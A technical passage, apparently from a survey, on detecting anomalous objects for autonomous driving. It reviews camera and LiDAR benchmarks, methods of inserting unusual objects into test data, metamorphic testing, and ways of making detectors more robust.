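Pixel measures also favour large objects, because benchmarks usually pool the pixels of all images. Suppose a test contains one cow of 100,000 pixels and 20 boxes of 200 pixels each. A model that marks the whole cow and misses every box has a pixel recall of 96%.

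SegmentMeIfYouCan, one of the main benchmarks, therefore also scores whole objects. An object counts as found if its overlap with the marked region exceeds a threshold, and a marked region counts as false if too little of it covers real anomalies. The object score is

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)

averaged over several thresholds.

### The test sets

| | Test images or scans | Source of the anomalies | Anomalous share |
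|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,068 | staged on streets | 0.12% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 hidden, 100 public | taken from Lost and Found | 0.23% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 hidden, 30 public | pasted into Cityscapes images | varies |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | photographs from the web | not listed |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AnomalyTrack | 100 hidden, 10 public | photographs from the web | 13.8% |
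| SegmentMeIfYouCan, ObstacleTrack | 327 hidden, 30 public | staged on streets | 0.12% |
| Spotting the Unexpected (LiDAR) | 8,022 hidden, 1,960 public | nearly all staged | a few dozen points in 100,000 |

The Lost and Found dataset contains images of small hazards on the road. Its labels are not always consistent, since they mark children as anomalies but not other people. *Fishyscapes* (2019) added its own labels to these images. The images were taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so a change of camera cannot explain the errors that a model trained on Cityscapes makes on them.

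The web photographs differ from Cityscapes in camera and scenery as well as in their objects, which include animals, rocks and construction machinery, many of them large. Random guessing would score an AP of about 14 on AnomalyTrack but 0.3 on ObstacleTrack, so the same AP is a larger improvement over chance on ObstacleTrack. ObstacleTrack also excludes everything off the road from scoring, which removes many potential false alarms.

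### Training with pasted outliers

A network can learn to give unfamiliar objects high scores if its training images contain some. The usual recipe cuts objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pastes them into street scenes:

new image = (1 − m) × street image + m × COCO image

where m is 1 on the pasted object and 0 elsewhere. The labels change in the same way.

In *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), the training penalty for a pasted pixel is its energy with the sign reversed, or zero if the energy is positive. The mattress pixel above, with an energy of −3.0, would have a penalty of 3.0. Training then pushes its raw scores down until their exponentials add up to 1 or less.

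Retraining the whole network this way can make it worse at its ordinary task, for instance by causing it to label pavements and fences as road. Liu, Ding and colleagues avoid this by freezing the network and training a small extra module called RPL. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues adjust only 0.21% of their network's parameters.

Pasted outliers moderately improve anomaly segmentation. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists RbA's AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found as 60.96 without them and 70.81 with them. On RoadAnomaly, the AP rises from 78.45 to 85.42.

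A network trained on pasted objects may also learn to recognise signs of pasting instead of unusual objects. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) introduces PEBAL, which trains a network to abstain on pixels it cannot classify. PEBAL scores 92 on Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are pasted too, but only 5 on the real obstacles of ObstacleTrack.

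### Results on camera images

Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, named NFlowJS as the best camera method of its time. It has an average precision (AP) of 56.9 on AnomalyTrack and 85.6 on ObstacleTrack. By 2026 the best listed AP results were 96.59 on AnomalyTrack and 95.29 on ObstacleTrack.

The next table combines AP figures from Yan and Elger, *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) and *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). The last two columns show results on hidden test images.

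| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 6.02 | 20.59 | – | – |
| PEBAL | 58.81 | 45.10 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| RPL | 70.61 | 71.60 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| RbA with outliers | 70.81 | 85.42 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| OoDDINO added to RPL | 93.12 | 87.13 | 87.3 | 94.1 |
| OoDDINO added to RbA | – | 95.21 | 85.6 | 94.5 |
| MultiShiftSeg | – | 90.17 | 91.92 | 95.29 |
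| PixOOD | 93.55 | 96.39 | 68.88 | 88.90 |
| LARAD | 77.81 | 94.13 | 96.59 | 90.61 |

Published results disagree on the maximum softmax baseline for Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Liu, Xiao and colleagues report an AP of 40.34 and an FPR95 of 10.36, while Yan and Elger report an AP of 6.02 and an FPR95 of 45.63. The first two figures appear to be swapped. If so, the baseline AP was 10.36 rather than 40.34, and progress has been greater than the OoDDINO comparison suggests.

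OoDDINO adds an object detector to an existing pixel method. The detector draws boxes around suspected anomalies, and a small network then sets separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes. When Liu, Xiao and colleagues used an off-the-shelf detector and treated everything outside its boxes as normal, the average precision of RPL, one such pixel method, fell from 71.60 to 63.33 on RoadAnomaly. The full system, whose detector also learned from maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty, reached 87.13. The improved detector still does worse on small anomalies, with a mean average precision of 46.5 on ObstacleTrack, compared with 87.0 for large ones.

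Methods without extra training vary widely in accuracy. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, sort the features of each image into five clusters and flag a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have low raw scores. This method reached an AP of 50.02 on RoadAnomaly, far below OoDDINO's 95.21. Their table also lists cDNP, another training-free method, which compares each pixel's features with the nearest examples from ordinary images. It reached 85.60, so the lack of training does not explain the whole gap.

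### Road layout and language models

Mu and colleagues argue that pasted COCO objects teach a network to look for unfamiliar textures. A traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane is a hazard even though its texture is familiar. They therefore move background objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road and label them as anomalies, which gives more than 6,000 training images. Adding these to two other training sets raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.08 to 94.13.

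This training brings the task a little closer to the everyday meaning of "anomalous", because an object's position alone can now make it an anomaly. But the training also has drawbacks. LARAD's FPR95 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found is 11.58, compared with 6.30 for RbA, and Mu and colleagues attribute its weaker results there to the very small, isolated obstacles. In their failure examples, the model flags a carriage and some distant mountains, neither of which resembles anything in its training scenes.

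Yan and Elger use the layout of the road to find unusual objects without retraining the network. An object on the road leaves a gap in the road mask, so their program fills in the road's outline and looks for gaps inside it. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If one matches with a confidence above 0.8, the program treats the gap as normal.

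This raised AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 17.20 to 67.41, and adding descriptions such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raised it to 75.01. On RoadAnomaly the whole procedure gained only about two points. The filter also applies the narrow definition of an anomaly, so if CLIP recognises an overturned truck as a truck, the program will discard it.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports another large gain from combining images and text, from 46.0 to 69.5 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The 46.0 is the score of an existing method, Mask2Anomaly, which Yan and Elger list at 69.41 on the public images. The two Mask2Anomaly scores may come from different subsets, so it is hard to tell how much of the 23.5-point difference is an improvement.

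These methods also differ in speed. LARAD processes 13.8 images a second and OoDDINO 3.5, although they ran on different hardware. At 15 m/s, a car travels 4.3 m between consecutive OoDDINO results.

### Whether the image benchmarks are worn out

The top scores are now so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. On AnomalyTrack, LARAD scores 96.59 and an older method, UNO, scores 96.33. On RoadAnomaly, PixOOD leads OoDDINO by 1.2 points, but the test has only 60 images, so each image is 1.7% of the set.

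RoadAnomaly's 60 images are enough to distinguish a method that scores 20 from one that scores 90, but too few to show that failures are rare. Even if a model handled all 60 perfectly, its true failure rate on similar scenes could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Researchers can also tune their methods to the dataset because its labels are public.

Scores on small sets do not transfer reliably either, so a ranking based on ten or thirty images can easily be wrong. PixOOD has the highest AP in the table on RoadAnomaly and one of the lowest on AnomalyTrack, although both sets consist of web photographs of similar hazards. DenseHybrid (2022) scores 61 on the ten public AnomalyTrack images and 78 on the hundred hidden ones, while RPL scores 97 on the thirty public ObstacleTrack images and 86 on the hidden ones.

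The object scores leave more room for improvement. RbA has an AP of 90.9 on AnomalyTrack but an F1 of only 46.8, and OoDDINO raises the F1 to at most 56.1. On ObstacleTrack, adding OoDDINO to RbA improves AP by less than 3 points but F1 by 29, from 60.9 to 89.9. The image benchmarks are therefore largely saturated in pixel AP, but they still test whether a model marks whole objects without false detections. Mu and colleagues report only pixel measures for LARAD, so it is hard to say how much it improves the object scores.

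The benchmarks also don't measure how often false alarms occur in ordinary driving, because their images were selected to contain anomalies, whereas a car can drive for hours without meeting one. LARAD's FPR95 of 0.07% on ObstacleTrack amounts to about 570 false pixels per image, roughly a quarter of the area of an average obstacle in that set. FPR95 doesn't reflect how those pixels are arranged. A simple filter can remove them if they are scattered along edges, but if they form one patch, the car has to respond to an obstacle that isn't there.

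### LiDAR results

For the LiDAR benchmark in *Spotting the Unexpected*, Nekrasov and colleagues used a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras to record 70 sequences containing anomalous objects. They came across the objects in two sequences by chance on public roads. They staged the other 68 by placing things like chairs, buckets and surfboards on quiet streets while two spotters watched for traffic.

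They then adapted five image methods to LiDAR. The last column follows from their recall and recognition scores, assuming that these pool the counts from all scans:

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | False objects per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.17 | 58.05 | 16.75% | 12 |
| Void classifier | 3.92 | 78.60 | 17.64% | 18 |
| Max logit | 0.95 | 81.49 | 26.14% | 89 |
| RbA | 0.81 | 100.0 | 24.04% | 57 |
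| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11 | 82.37 | 2.25% | 57 |

The deep ensemble compares three separately trained networks and treats disagreement as a warning. The void classifier learns an extra class from objects that have no class of their own. Max logit uses the largest raw score. Monte Carlo dropout repeats part of the calculation 50 times with random parts of the network switched off.

Even the best method is far from usable. With its FPR95 of 58%, in a scan of 100,000 points with 40 anomalous ones, it would wrongly flag about 58,000 normal points while detecting 38 anomalous ones. RbA, which scores above 90 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, hardly works here.

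Anomalous objects are hard to detect partly because few laser points land on small ones. But the networks also misclassify large objects with high confidence. In one example, the network confidently labels a chair on the road as "other vehicle", so no score based on uncertainty can detect the error.

The evaluation is lenient in some respects. It covers only objects within 50 m that have at least five points, although a car at 100 km/h needs about 81 m to stop. It also excludes errors on objects such as parking meters and utility boxes, which appeared in the training data without a proper class. Current methods tend to flag these objects, so the false alarm rate on a real street would probably be higher.

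Newer work has added both methods and test data. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) use *Spotting the Unexpected* together with SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a class label for each LiDAR point, and treat SemanticKITTI's leftover classes, "other-structure" and "other-object", as anomalies. This is an easy way to get more test cases, but a typical "other-object" is a bench or a rubbish bin, and most of these stand beside the road, where they are not a hazard.

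*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduces three more test sets based on existing recordings. Its method matches or beats a deep ensemble and gives most normal points low anomaly scores. The normal points it scores higher are mostly at the borders between classes such as road and pavement, in rare classes, or at long range.

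## How unusual objects are put into test data

Unusual objects turn up too seldom for researchers to wait for them. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a Waymo figure of one accident per 210,000 km on average, and they note that rare scenes are dangerous to test as well as hard to collect. Researchers therefore often add the objects themselves. Their methods differ in how much of the finished scene is real:

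| Method | Street | Unusual object | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recorded drives | recorded | recorded | people |
| Staging | recorded | recorded | people |
| Pasting | recorded | photograph from elsewhere | outline of the cut-out |
| Diffusion inpainting | recorded | generated | segmentation model |
| Camera and LiDAR insertion | recorded | 3D model | position of the 3D model |
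| Simulation | 3D models | 3D model | simulator |
| World model | generated | generated | requested layout, if there is one |

Methods further down the table give researchers more control over which objects appear and where, but less assurance that a detector would treat the real objects the same way.

### Searching recordings and staging objects

A search like the one behind CODA yields real objects in real traffic, but it requires a huge stock of recordings and finds only objects that the program can detect. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer et al., 2023) notes that in most parts of CODA the objects are mainly beside the road and have little to do with the car's path, although CODA was meant to collect objects that block it.

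Researchers can also make an ordinary object "unknown" by keeping it out of the training data. BDD-Anomaly does this with motorcycles, bicycles and trains, and Vistas-NP does it with people. The labels already exist, so this method takes little extra work, and it gave Vistas-NP 11,167 test images, more than any other set in the survey. But the objects are still common ones. The excluded class must also look different from the remaining classes, because labelling a train as a bus is an understandable mistake.

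Real training data can also contain the supposedly unknown objects. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) point out in *AnoVox* that objects such as dogs often appear in street recordings without a label, so a network may already treat them as background.

Staging lets researchers choose the objects. The Lost and Found recordings, from the Stuttgart area, contain 42 types, including toys and other small hazards. Each new object requires another trip to a street where nobody will drive into it, so staged sets grow slowly. They also tend to show quiet roads. The Lost and Found recordings show small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks, where the object is often the only thing on the tarmac. A model could do well on these scenes by flagging anything on the road, which would be useless in traffic.

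### Pasting a cut-out into a photograph

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, made their Static test set as follows:

1. Take a street image from Cityscapes.
2. Cut an object out of Pascal VOC, a general photo collection that comes with outlines. The object belongs to one of 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as sofa, cow or boat.
3. Give it a random size and position anywhere except on the recording car. Mammals land more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half.
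4. Adjust the object to the look of the Cityscapes camera.
5. Label every pixel inside the outline as anomalous.

Once the program is written, making another image takes almost no effort, but the results can be unrealistic. For example, a sofa can appear above the rooftops. Blum and colleagues accepted this so that anomalies would be about equally likely in nearly every part of the image, which stops a model from relying on position to find them. They could not correct shadows or the direction of the light, because that requires a 3D model of the object.

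They also add artificial fog to some of the street images so that a model can't simply compare the test image with the known Cityscapes originals. They say the fog covers only the normal pixels. If so, a pasted object in a foggy scene could stand out just because it has no fog over it.

A second set, Fishyscapes Web, takes new objects from the internet every three months, so developers cannot tune a method to them in advance.

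### Painting an object in with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text. Inpainting applies this to one region of an existing picture. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) use it to add objects to street scenes:

1. A segmentation model that accepts text finds "the road", and the program picks a region of random size on it.
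2. The image generator Stable Diffusion repaints that region to match a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat".
3. The segmentation model looks for a cat in the repainted area. If it finds one, the cat's outline becomes the label. Otherwise the program discards the image.
4. The program keeps the new pixels inside a softened version of the outline and restores the original photograph elsewhere, because the repainting can also alter things like lane markings.

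The generator adapts the object's lighting to the scene, which is most noticeable at night. It also tends to make a bird smaller than a rubbish bin, though the object often fills whatever region the generator is given. Restricting objects to the road helped somewhat. People preferred these images in 43% of comparisons with random placement, preferred random placement in 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest. A second pass with a generative model, meant to blend the object in better, improved only 4% of the images and made 25% clearly less realistic, so the researchers left it out.

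If the segmentation model in step 3 cannot recognise an object, the object never enters the test set, so the method probably favours typical-looking sheep and mattresses over unusual ones. The method also produces no LiDAR data.

Inpainting allows the same kinds of object to be tested in different surroundings. De Jorge and colleagues added 25 kinds of object to three sets of street images. Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 93.9 on streets from Cityscapes, its training dataset. Its AP fell to 85.5 on Indian streets and 72.8 on images taken at night or in bad weather. Since the kinds of object were the same, most of the drop must come from the surroundings.

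### Inserting a 3D model into camera and LiDAR data

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, wrote a program that inserts the same object consistently into the camera and LiDAR data of KITTI recordings:

1. A segmentation network picks out the LiDAR points on the road. The program turns them into a surface, chooses a position and heading on it, and rejects the position if the new object would collide with an existing one.
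2. A virtual LiDAR with the settings of the real one sends out rays. Where a ray first hits the 3D model, it produces a point. The program then deletes a few points at random and adds small errors to the others, to imitate weak echoes and imprecise measurements.
3. The program removes the recorded points that the object would hide.
4. The graphics software Blender draws the model as the camera would see it, and a neural network adjusts its colours to the photograph. Objects nearer to the camera stay in front.
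5. The model's known position gives the new label. If the insertion hides more than 90% of another object, that object no longer counts in the evaluation.

A car 1.8 m wide and 10 m away hides a strip 5.4 m wide at a distance of 30 m. Without step 3, the points in that strip would remain, and the laser would seem to have passed through the car. Step 2 corrects the number of points on the car, because a scan copied from 10 m to 20 m would otherwise have about four times as many points as a real car at that distance.

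Gao and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones. The first two measures in the next table compare neural network features of the altered data with those of real data, and lower values are better. The third is the average overlap between the object's box in the image and its box in the point cloud.

| | Image distance | Point cloud distance | Overlap between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste, valid position | 107.6 | 115.6 | 0.30 |
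| 3D model, random position | 91.3 | 111.1 | 0.83 |
| 3D model, valid position (MultiTest) | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.82 |
| Separate tools for camera and LiDAR | 65.6 | 133.6 | 0.01 |

The separate tools produce the most realistic images, partly because they insert only one object per scene. When MultiTest also inserted only one, its image distance was 62.5. But the separate tools put the object in different places for the two sensors, so a fusion detector receives one car that appears only in the camera image and another that appears only in the lidar data. A detector's failure on such data is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real road.

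The method mainly requires a library of 3D models. Gao and colleagues started with 3,483 cars from the public collection ShapeNet and removed faulty models and uncommon vehicles, such as racing cars. The remaining 1,674 are ordinary, so the results concern familiar cars in difficult places. The same steps would work for a sofa or a fallen sign, but the program deletes points without regard to material, so it would not capture how a black or mirror-like surface weakens the echo.

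### Building the whole scene in a simulator

AnoVox uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues collected 178 objects by hand, including 33 animals and 53 household items, and added them to the simulator. In each 20-second scenario, the car follows a set route, and at some point an object appears near the middle of a lane. The simulator outputs camera images, LiDAR points and exact labels for both.

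Strange objects cause traffic jams in the simulator, as they would in reality, so the researchers turned all the traffic lights on the route green and diverted other vehicles from the blocked lane to let the car reach the object. The diverted vehicles drive differently from those in the training data, so they have separate labels and evaluators can exclude them.

Simulation, unlike recording, lets researchers know exactly what the training data contain, so they can guarantee that an ape in the test is new to the model. Only 14.8% of frames in the camera data contain a visible anomaly, which makes false alarms easier to study than in datasets where every image has one.

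One drawback of simulation, which Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues acknowledge, is that its images differ from real ones. Vassilev and colleagues ran most of their perception tests in CARLA and then checked the findings against recordings from a real test vehicle, but only qualitatively. They consider simulated data alone insufficient for training in high-risk environments. Poor placement can also waste the control that a simulator offers. According to Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, most objects in StreetHazards, an earlier CARLA test set with 250 kinds of object, are in places that don't matter for driving.

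*AD4AD* (2026) tests anomaly detection methods on 1,850 frames from AnoVox, which it calls the largest dataset of its kind for driving.

### Generating camera and LiDAR data with a world model

A world model is a neural network that has learned how scenes look and change, and can generate new ones. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate LiDAR point clouds that match its own sensors, along with the camera images. Waymo can therefore generate scenes that its cars have never recorded. Its examples include an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

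Engineers can start from a recorded drive or an ordinary dashcam video and change it. They can use a written instruction to alter the weather or create an entire scene, and a layout to set the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also move the car with driving commands, and the surroundings change to match, so a test can continue after the car brakes or swerves. According to Waymo, methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the car strays too far from the original route.

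Waymo shows examples but gives no measurements of their realism. Measuring the realism of the elephant would be difficult because it would require LiDAR scans of real elephants on roads. The camera image may look convincing while the point cloud has the wrong density or shape, and few people could tell. Even if a car avoids the generated elephant, the accuracy of the test is unknown. Waymo considers simulations made from real footage the most realistic and factual, but footage of an elephant in traffic is hard to find.

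### Searching for the insertion that causes a failure

Most random insertions are easy for a detector. Search-based generation therefore tries many and keeps those that cause trouble. The search can vary the object's shape, as 3D-VField does, or the viewpoint, as ViewFool does. MultiTest varies the choice of car, its position and its heading. It rates each altered scene by

0.5 × missed objects + 0.25 × false detections + 0.25 × worst location error

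Nearby errors count for more. With a sensor range of 100 m, a missed car adds 0.9 to the first term if it is 10 m away and 0.2 if it is 80 m away. False detections also count for more if the detector is confident. The program tries up to five times to insert a car and keeps the first insertion that raises the rating. It then tries to add another car to the same scene, up to a total of three.

Gao and colleagues started from 200 KITTI scenes. Random insertion lowered the 3D AP of four detectors by an average of 9.0 points, and guided insertion lowered it by 22.8. The average number of missed objects was 72 with random insertion and 108 with guided insertion. The guided search therefore finds more failures from the same number of starting scenes, but it does not measure how often a detector fails on the road, because it discards the insertions that the detector handled well.

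### Metamorphic testing: checking the result without new labels

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on two related inputs, so nobody has to know the correct answer for either. DeepTest applied the idea to steering angles. For object insertion, the expected relation is

detections in the new scene = detections in the original scene + the inserted object

Suppose a detector reports two cars and a cyclist in an unlabelled recording, and a program then inserts another car at a known position well away from them. The detector should now report three cars and the cyclist. If the cyclist is missing from the new output, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The test reveals this error without anyone having to label the scene.

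Bounding boxes shift slightly whenever the input changes, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. Gao and colleagues allow some tolerance, based on average precision. Their search also uses KITTI's labels, so the method's full benefit would come with unlabelled recordings.

The relation has two weak points. If the detector misses a pedestrian both before and after the insertion, the two outputs agree and the test passes. The inserted object may also hide part of another object. Under the 90% rule, missing a cyclist who is 80% hidden still counts as an error, although too little of the cyclist may be visible to detect.

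Only part of the relation applies to a novel object. Evaluators cannot require a closed-set detector to report a sofa, but they can still require its detections of other road users to stay the same when the sofa is added.

### When a model detects the insertion instead of the object

An inserted object can differ from its surroundings in ways that a real one would not, for example because its edge is too sharp or the light falls on it from the wrong side. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that the lighting and orientation of the objects pasted into Fishyscapes give anomaly detectors a cue that real anomalies lack.

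PEBAL's far lower score on real obstacles than on pasted objects fits this criticism, but the two test sets also differ in their streets and in the size of the objects. Blum and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect itself. Between March and June 2019 they improved the pasting for Fishyscapes Web by matching the object's colours to the photograph more closely and adding blur and glow. These are the AP scores before and after, along with those for real objects from Lost and Found:

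| Method | Pasted, March | Pasted, June | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Maximum softmax | 17.7 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 50.4 | 36.5 | 3.5 |
| Learned density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| Learned density, several layers | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |

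The three density methods learn which internal network features are common in ordinary street scenes and flag rare ones. Their scores fell by between a quarter and a half when the pasting improved, while every other method's score held steady or rose. The June set also contained new objects, so the pasting was not the only change. But new objects alone are unlikely to have lowered scores only for the methods most sensitive to how an image looks. The density methods had probably been detecting the pasting to a large extent.

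Scores are much lower on real objects partly because those objects are smaller, which makes the task harder for any method. Comparing each score with random guessing roughly corrects for this. The density methods do 19 to 30 times better than chance on the March images, 11 to 15 times better on the June images and 10 to 14 times better on the real ones. By this rough measure, the better pasting in the June images removed most of the density methods' false advantage.

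Such details can affect which method a developer chooses. A developer who went by the March scores would have chosen the learned density over several layers, which scored 78.9, and rejected Dirichlet DeepLab, which scored 27.7. On real objects, the learned density scores 4.3 and Dirichlet DeepLab scores 34.3.

One check is to insert familiar objects too, so that a model that flags everything artificial will produce false alarms. De Jorge and colleagues did this with cars and people, following Fishyscapes, but their main scores pool these pixels with all the others and so do not show how often a model flags an inserted car. A simpler control would be to cut out a patch of road and blend it back into the same place. Since this adds no object, any alarm there would be a reaction to the blending.

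Another check is to train a model on one kind of insertion and test it on another. Mask2Anomaly scores 93.9 on the painted objects in Cityscapes after training on pasted cut-outs, and 94.7 after training on painted objects of the same classes. Training on images that contain the diffusion model's traces therefore gave it almost no advantage. The same change raised RPL's score from 88.4 to 94.3, so RPL may have learned some of those traces. The traces cannot explain all of its improvement, because the painted training images also raised its score on real objects from Lost and Found, from 58.4 to 69.2.

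A simulator also avoids the problem, because the same software draws the street and the object. On AnoVox, RbA reached an AP of only 0.7, and a LiDAR method called REAL reached 0.14. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues think the missing cue is one reason. There must also be others, since they trained both methods on just 2,975 simulated frames and scored them on half-metre cells instead of pixels or points, which makes anomalies even rarer in the data. Scores calculated directly on the sensor data were higher.

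If inserted objects are also used for training, a detector can learn the traces that insertion leaves. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that even faint edges around pasted objects made the trained detectors worse. It therefore produced the same scene several times with different kinds of blending, so that the edges no longer helped to predict the object. This raised AP by 8 points over pasting without blending, although none of the blends looked perfect to a person.

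Generative editing needs similar care. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which uses it to add camouflage to vehicles, discards images with invented vehicles, merged objects or distorted outlines. It then tests whether slightly blurring the image or running a second diffusion model over the whole image hides the remaining traces of editing. De Jorge and colleagues had found that such a second pass usually had no effect or made the images worse, but they judged the images by eye, and a trained detector may react to traces that people do not notice.

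## What makes detectors more robust

A detector can score higher on distorted data because it has improved in general or because distortion lowers its score less. Suppose a detector scores 80 on ordinary data and 60 under shear. A new version that scores 85 and 65 finds more sheared cars, but shear still lowers its score by 20 points. Shear lowers the score of another version, which scores 80 and 65, by only 15 points, so that version is more robust, although both new versions score 65 under shear.

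Size correction, deblurring and training on pasted outliers each address a single problem. Researchers have also tried methods that might help against many distortions at once.

### More varied training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of recordings to the training data. Dong and colleagues tried three kinds on LiDAR detectors. Part-aware augmentation divides each object into parts and alters the parts at random, dropout deletes points, and PointCutMix replaces points in one scan with points from another. These are the average scores over the KITTI-C distortions:

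| Augmentation | SECOND | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.45 | 72.59 |
| Part-aware | 70.63 | 65.93 |
| Dropout | 71.29 | 67.91 |
| PointCutMix | 68.97 | 64.43 |

SECOND with dropout gains the most, at 0.84 points, while PV-RCNN loses at least 4.68 points with every method. Dong and colleagues say this is because the augmentations lowered the scores on clean data, and the scores on distorted data fell with them.

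Augmenting camera and LiDAR data together was far worse, cutting the average score of the fusion detector Focals Conv from 71.87 to between 25.07 and 55.32, depending on the combination. The image methods blend two photographs or paste part of one into another, so the image and the point cloud may no longer have shown the same scene.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested part-aware augmentation, along with a filter that deletes isolated LiDAR points before detection. The table shows AP points lost, so lower is better:

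| | Neither | Augmentation | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, mean of all distortions | 11.01 | 10.85 | 13.60 | 13.38 |
| Cars, shear | 39.71 | 39.72 | 40.06 | 39.97 |
| Cars, free-form deformation | 34.93 | 34.34 | 40.55 | 40.02 |
| Cars, scale | 6.97 | 7.01 | 9.40 | 9.42 |
| Pedestrians, mean of all distortions | 7.84 | 6.83 | 7.70 | 6.65 |
| Pedestrians, shear | 16.91 | 13.22 | 16.85 | 12.87 |
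| Pedestrians, free-form deformation | 11.74 | 9.50 | 11.70 | 9.34 |

Augmentation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on pedestrians. It hardly helps with sheared cars, perhaps because much of the loss there comes from labels that no longer fit, which extra training cannot correct. The benefit also depends on the detector. PointRCNN's mean loss on pedestrians fell from 7.08 to 3.73 points, but PV-RCNN's rose from 8.71 to 10.60.

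The filter makes car detection worse under almost every distortion. Even under rotation, which is nearly harmless by itself, the loss rises from 0.52 to 3.19 points. The filter probably deletes points that the detector needs, whether or not the car is distorted.

A detector's architecture makes little difference to how much performance it loses under geometric distortions. One-stage detectors, which output boxes directly, lose 10.66 points on average over all distortions, while two-stage detectors, which refine a first set of proposals, lose 11.21. Under shear, one-stage detectors lose slightly more (40.07 points against 39.49).

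Augmentation has worked better for 2D detection in camera images. Michaelis and colleagues changed the visual style of the training images, which alters textures but largely preserves shapes. This made detectors much more robust to all 15 image corruptions they tested without extra labels, though none of these corruptions alters single objects.

### When a second sensor helps

Fusion helps most when only one sensor's data are distorted. If the image is blurred, the LiDAR points still show where a car is. But scale, shear, rotation and the moving-object distortion change both inputs.

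Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, measured the difference by applying heavy "motion blur" to one sensor or both. For LiDAR, this is the random jitter from Robo3D, which does not imitate a moving object. The table gives mAP on nuScenes:

| Detector | Unaltered | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTR3D | 67.4 | 46.2 | 57.3 | 34.7 |
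| TransFusion | 67.3 | 63.2 | 53.1 | 50.9 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 50.8 |
| Decouple-and-recouple network | 69.5 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 52.8 |

BEVFusion loses 4.3 points when the camera image is blurred and 10.9 when the LiDAR points are jittered. When both happen, it loses 17.7 points, more than the sum of the separate losses, because neither sensor can make up for the other.

How a detector combines its sensors also affects its robustness. TransFusion makes its first proposals from LiDAR and uses the images to refine them, which may be why it loses only 4.1 points on blurred images, compared with 21.2 for FUTR3D. But it depends more on LiDAR than FUTR3D does, and loses 14.2 points under jitter, compared with 10.1 for FUTR3D.

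Adding a second sensor can also make a detector worse if that sensor's data is distorted. Suppose LiDAR correctly places an unusually tall car at 30 m, while the camera branch places it at 25 m because its estimate is based on a normal car height. A network that weighted both equally would place the car at 27.5 m. The LiDAR estimate alone would pass all four nuScenes distance thresholds, but the combined estimate would pass only the loosest.

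### Keeping the sensors' errors apart

BEVFusion processes the camera and LiDAR features together, so errors from one sensor can spoil good information from the other. The network by Ding and colleagues separates the features before it combines them:

1. A shared encoder extracts features that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and size. Training penalises the squared difference between the camera's version and the LiDAR's version.
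2. Two further encoders extract what only one sensor can supply, such as colour or precise depth. Another penalty discourages overlap between these features and the shared ones.
3. Three "experts" process the camera features, the LiDAR features and the combination. Each also draws on the shared features.
4. A small network gives the experts weights that add up to 1, and the final map is the weighted sum of their outputs.

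The two penalties alone would allow a useless solution in which all features are zero, since such features match perfectly and overlap with nothing. To prevent this, an additional detection head has to find objects during training using only the shared features.

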